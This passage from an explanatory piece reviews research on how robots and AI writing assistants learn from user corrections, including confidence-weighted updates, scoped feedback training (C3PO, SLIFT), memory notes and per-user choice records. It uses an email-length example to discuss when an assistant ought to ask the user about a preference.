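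In a simulation, a clumsy user who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body had to correct it at 5.2 moments on average when the robot updated every feature, and at 3.6 when it updated only one. Twelve people then tried both methods on a real arm. Updating one feature at a time produced fewer changes in the wrong direction. When both the height and the angle were wrong at the start, it also led to more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, the robot kept the correct angle better this way but learned the height less well.

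Participants felt they had less to undo with the one-feature method, although their corrections didn't take less time or force. The robot had only three features to choose from, and the researchers had told participants how each version learned.

### When no known feature fits

A robot that updates one feature after every correction will do so even when the person cares about a property it can't represent. Suppose it tracks the distance to the table but not the angle of the cup. If the person straightens the cup and accidentally lowers the arm a little, the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

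Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, made the robot learn less when its features explain a push badly. The robot first estimates how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup wastes most of its force, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot's confidence in its explanation is

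confidence = c / (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²)

where c is a constant. Suppose the person pushes with a strength of 5. If 4.9 would have been enough to lower the cup as much, the denominator is about 1. If 1 would have been enough, the denominator is 24 and the confidence is about 24 times lower.

The researchers used pushes whose purpose they knew to relate this confidence to p, the probability that a feature the robot knows about explains the push. The update then becomes

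change in weight = α × p × (difference in the feature)

With p = 1 the robot makes the full update, and with p = 0 it makes none. In the researchers' example, a person straightened a cup held by a robot that tracked only the distance to the table. With the ordinary update, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its path swung up and down. With the new update, the path stayed smooth and the weight on distance to the table changed much less. When the person did want the cup closer to the table, the robot learned this correctly with either update.

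Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong feature can sometimes explain a person's push on the robot quite well, and that this happens more often when the robot can represent more kinds of preference. The problem should be worse for a language model, which can come up with a plausible reason for almost any complaint.

A robot's explanation for one push from a person may not fit the next five, so more corrections can expose a wrong explanation. This works best if the robot considers the pushes together. Earlier methods interpreted each push separately, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a robot that learns from the connections between them.

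### Written feedback applied too widely

In a written correction, unlike a push, the user can say where it applies, but the model may still apply it elsewhere. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They put feedback like this in the prompt of Mistral 7B, a small language model, and told it to use the feedback only where relevant. The model followed the feedback but also changed its answers to unrelated requests.

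The researchers used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in certain contexts. They wrote half themselves and generated the rest with GPT-4. One was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. It should change the model's answer to a request to write a queue in Python, but not its answer to a question about the Haitian revolution. The hardest cases are just outside the feedback's scope, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but needs an answer in words.

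Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training examples. GPT-4 invents requests to which the feedback applies and similar requests to which it doesn't, and the researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. For each request within the scope, the model writes its usual answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. Training minimises

loss = L(inside) + λ₁ × L(unrelated) + λ₂ × L(just outside)

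The first term makes the revised answers more likely than the usual ones. The other two teach the model to keep giving its original answers elsewhere. These are the average results for four of the methods tested:

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the input | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the input, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
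| Training only on requests within the scope | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A perfect method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. Training only on requests within the scope gave the smallest improvement and the largest unwanted change. C3PO trained on those requests in the same way but added examples where the feedback didn't apply, which greatly reduced the unwanted change. Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted change but also removed much of the improvement. A stricter constraint, a form of KL penalty on requests outside the scope, weakened the improvement too.

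The feedback in the input works much like a saved note that the model reads before every reply, so these results show how a correctly worded note can affect the wrong tasks. But Mistral 7B is far weaker than current assistants, so its scores don't show how often those assistants misapply a note.

In C3PO, GPT-4 decides a correction's scope when it invents the requests, so the training doesn't discover the scope either. The decision is fairly easy if the feedback mentions emails to the user's boss. Given only "too long", GPT-4 would have to guess whether reports belong inside the scope or just outside it. If it guessed wrong, the training would teach the model the wrong scope.

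### Sorting the parts of a message

Most real messages don't state a scope. SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that splits messages into parts, tries to infer one from how each part relates to the original request. It sorts the parts into three groups:

- A requirement is something that every fully correct answer to the request must satisfy.
- An optional refinement is compatible with the request, but a correct answer could leave it out.
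- The remaining parts contain nothing to learn, for example because they are unclear, contradict the request or ask for something else.

The researchers illustrate this with a message that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The correction and the length limit are requirements, the analogy is an optional refinement, and the poem gives the model nothing to learn about the original task. They also instruct the model not to assume that the original request required something just because the user asked for it later. Otherwise it might treat every new request as pointing to a fault in its first answer.

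SLIFT then trains two adapters. The Generalist learns from requirements, using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation from user replies, so these lessons change the model's default behavior. The Specialist reads each request and the Generalist's draft. It either leaves the draft alone or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist carries out in a single revision.

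In one test, the task was to write an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard and advice on publishing it. The Generalist's draft covered everything. The Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan the email more easily, and an evaluator preferred the revised version.

The Specialist learns only refinements whose relevance is visible in the request or the draft. Suppose a chef asks for a kitchen analogy to explain a computer network. The next person's question about networks may contain no sign that a kitchen analogy would help, so the Specialist shouldn't learn to suggest it. This restriction helps the Specialist learn which tasks a refinement suits, but not which people want it, because the same two adapters serve everyone. It could learn that emails to busy managers should be short, but an assistant still needs a user-specific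 store to remember that one person likes short emails.

### Learning when to leave an answer alone

The researchers tested SLIFT on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B. In 15,000 exchanges from real chats, SLIFT classified only 18–19% of the parts as requirements, the one category that by its criteria justified changing the model's default behaviour. It classified 43–44% as optional refinements and the rest as containing nothing to learn.

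Simulated users gave much clearer feedback than real users. Another language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was about the answer, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Feedback met all these conditions in 50.4% of tasks with real users and 97.0% with simulated users. Comparing similar kinds of task narrowed the gap only slightly, to 54.0% and 96.7%. Models would therefore probably learn a real user's preferences more slowly than they learned a simulated user's.

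The sorting makes some lessons too broad. The independent model checked 500 parts from real chats that SLIFT had classed as requirements. It classed 422 the same way, 44 as optional refinements and 22 as containing nothing to learn, and was uncertain about the other 12. About one in eight of these lessons would therefore have changed the default without good reason.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are Ministral3-14B's scores for following instructions after training on real chats:

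| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 |
| Full SLIFT | 69.7 |
| Whole message treated as one part | 67.9 |
| Requirements and refinements in the same adapter | 67.6 |
| No examples of leaving a draft alone | 57.6 |

Putting both kinds of lesson in one adapter lowered the score by about two points. Removing the examples where the draft should be left alone lowered it by twelve, leaving the model well below its original score. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, falling from 86.4 to 72.2 when those examples were removed, compared with an original score of 82.6. A Specialist trained only on drafts that needed improvement will probably try to improve every draft, even if this breaks an instruction the draft already followed. The full version changed about 13% of answers on this test and none of the 12,032 answers on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

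SLIFT and C3PO both depended heavily on examples in which a correction doesn't apply. Complaint logs contain few of these, because users rarely report that an email's length was fine. A developer has to create them or find them in work that users accepted, such as the report in the writing example.

### Notes taken from other tasks

The SLIFT experiments also included four memory systems that save notes. On average, all four scored below the original model:

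| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Memory systems | 43.0–47.5 | 43.4–48.1 |
| Retrieving whole past exchanges | 48.8–49.0 | 49.4–49.6 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

These scores are weak evidence against saving a user's preferences. The systems built their memories from simulated feedback on one set of tasks. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the models on other tasks, so the experiment measured whether lessons from one task helped with another. A note that someone wants short emails is instead meant to help when that person asks for another email. Users also had no chance to edit or delete a bad note.

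The results show that adding remembered material can make answers worse than adding nothing. Possible causes include bad summaries and irrelevant notes, like the note about apples that Kimi K2.5 kept referring to in an earlier test. Retrieving whole exchanges did less harm than most of the memory systems, which suggests that turning exchanges into notes may have lost or distorted information. The researchers didn't separate these causes.

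If irrelevance is the main problem, a note should specify when it applies, as the best-followed rules in the TellOnce tests did, and the assistant should retrieve it only in those cases. Specifying this also makes a note easier for the user to correct. Someone who sees "Prefers short writing" may not realise that it affects reports, but would probably notice a mistake in "Keep emails and reports short".

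### Counting choices instead of interpreting words

When people choose from a fixed list, a system can record their corrections without interpreting any words. In *Jev-DLC*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a model picks one option and the user either accepts it or replaces it with another. The model stays fixed, while a small record for each user, at most 324 bytes in the tests, adjusts the model's scores for the options.

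Part of the record counts how often the user ended up with each option. It adds this amount to an option's score:

2 × ln((times chosen + 0.5) / (all choices + 0.5K))

where K is the number of different options on the list. Compared with an option the user has never chosen, one earlier choice multiplies an option's odds by 9, and three multiply them by 49. This part adapts quickly, but only when the same options come up again.

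The record also stores the direction of each correction, from the rejected option to the preferred one, using the capped passive-aggressive step. This can affect choices between options that the user hasn't seen before:

change in the score gap between two later options = step × similarity

The similarity measures how closely the difference between the later options resembles the difference between the corrected ones, as the model represents them. Step size and scope are separate factors in this formula. A step of 0.5 changes the later gap by 0.5 when the similarity is 1, but a step of any size has no effect when the similarity is 0. The system keeps one set of scores that uses the counts and another that doesn't, and gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate for that user.

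Feng and colleagues tested the method on 711 film-tagging decisions by 92 people, with 15 possible tags. It predicted 44.8% of their choices, compared with 39.4% for the fixed model alone and 42.4% when the model was given the user's last four interactions. But counting past choices and giving older ones less weight reached 43.9%, and the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain may therefore come from people's tendency to reuse the same tags.

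On news, where each decision involved new articles, the method predicted 29.7% of choices. This was better than the fixed model's 28.0% but worse than the 31.3% for PPlug, which keeps a running average of what the user has preferred. In the film task, earlier corrections pointed in somewhat the same direction as later ones, with a similarity of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. For news, the similarity was −0.03, so a user's choice between two articles was apparently little help in predicting their later choice between two others.

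Email length is closer to the film task because the same choice recurs. A writing assistant could count how often a user accepts, shortens or lengthens emails. It would need to count reports separately, because emails are much more frequent and would soon determine the length of both.

### Preferences that events have overtaken

A correction can apply to the right tasks and still last too long. The note about marathon training was right until the user sprained an ankle. The scope of a preference like this includes how long it applies as well as what kind of task it applies to.

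Feng and colleagues tested their method on artificial sequences of choices, some of which included a change in the user's preferences. After a partial change, the method was right 23.1% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the fixed model. It also did worse when preferences stayed the same (24.0% against 25.6%), so outdated preferences can't fully explain its lower accuracy. It did slightly better when an old preference returned after a change (25.2% against 24.8%). Each test had only eight simulated users, and these differences are too small to show how well the method handles changing preferences.

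Letting every preference fade at the same rate is crude because some should last longer than others. An assistant should remember the spelling of a client's name for years, but a request for brief replies during a trip should expire when the trip ends. If the user has mentioned such a limit, the assistant can save it with the preference. If not, it can check with the user when something happens that conflicts with the preference. For example, if a user training for a marathon mentions a sprained ankle, the assistant should ask about the training plan before suggesting another long run, even if it saved the note about the marathon only a day earlier.

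### Three complaints about long emails

The user has complained three times about the length of emails, cut a draft in half on Friday, and accepted one report without comment. The writing assistant can start by changing only length. Friday's edit may also have removed a greeting or a list, but the evidence for shortening is stronger because the complaints and the edit both support it.

The assistant could also apply a version of Bobu and colleagues' efficiency test to the edit. The easiest way to shorten a draft is to delete part of it. If the user removed two paragraphs and left the rest alone, length explains the edit well. If the user rewrote nearly every sentence and the draft happened to get shorter, length may not have been the main problem, and the assistant should give it less weight and look for another explanation, such as repetition or tone.

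SLIFT's sorting rule helps determine whether the complaint is relevant to other users. If the user originally asked for fewer than 150 words, the assistant broke a requirement, and its developer has a reason to improve how the shared model follows length limits. If the request set no limit, a 300-word email could have been a correct answer, so the complaint is an optional refinement and belongs in this user's notes.

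The accepted report is a little evidence that the preference covers only emails. Suppose the two explanations, "shorter emails" and "shorter everything", start out equally likely. Someone who wanted only shorter emails might accept a four-page report without comment 90% of the time, while someone who wanted everything shorter might still do so 45% of the time, because people are busy. Acceptance without comment is then twice as likely under "shorter emails", which raises the probability of that explanation from 50% to about 67%.

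A suitable note would be "Aim for about 150 words in emails. The user complained about three longer ones. The user has not discussed report length." The note includes the evidence as well as the conclusion, so the assistant can revise it if the user later complains about a report.

### When to ask

More complaints about emails would not resolve the uncertainty about reports, because both explanations predict them equally well. A tenth complaint would leave the probability at 67%. To resolve it, the assistant has to wait for another report or ask the user.

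Asking is worthwhile when

cost of the question < chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the assistant guesses that reports should stay long, with a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If a mistake would take the user a minute to notice and correct, guessing would take up 20 seconds of the user's time on average, so it would be better to ask a question that takes five seconds to answer. The assistant should wait to ask until the user requests a report, since the user would gain nothing from the question if they never requested another one.

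For the next email, the assistant can write a shorter draft without asking. The evidence for this is stronger than for a broader change, and the user can restore the longer version if the guess is wrong. If there is a 10% chance of that and restoring it takes ten seconds, the expected delay is one second, which is less time than asking would take.

Asking is more valuable when the user may not notice a mistake. If the assistant shortens a safety report by removing a warning, the user may find out only after someone has acted on the report. The assistant should ask before making such a cut, even if it is fairly sure the user likes short reports.

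Asking too many questions is also a problem, as developers found with coding agents that kept asking for confirmation. The writing assistant can interrupt less by asking once, when the answer will affect the work, and offering a default: "I've kept this report at full length. Would you like a shorter version?" If the user says yes, it should shorten the report and ask whether to do the same with future ones.
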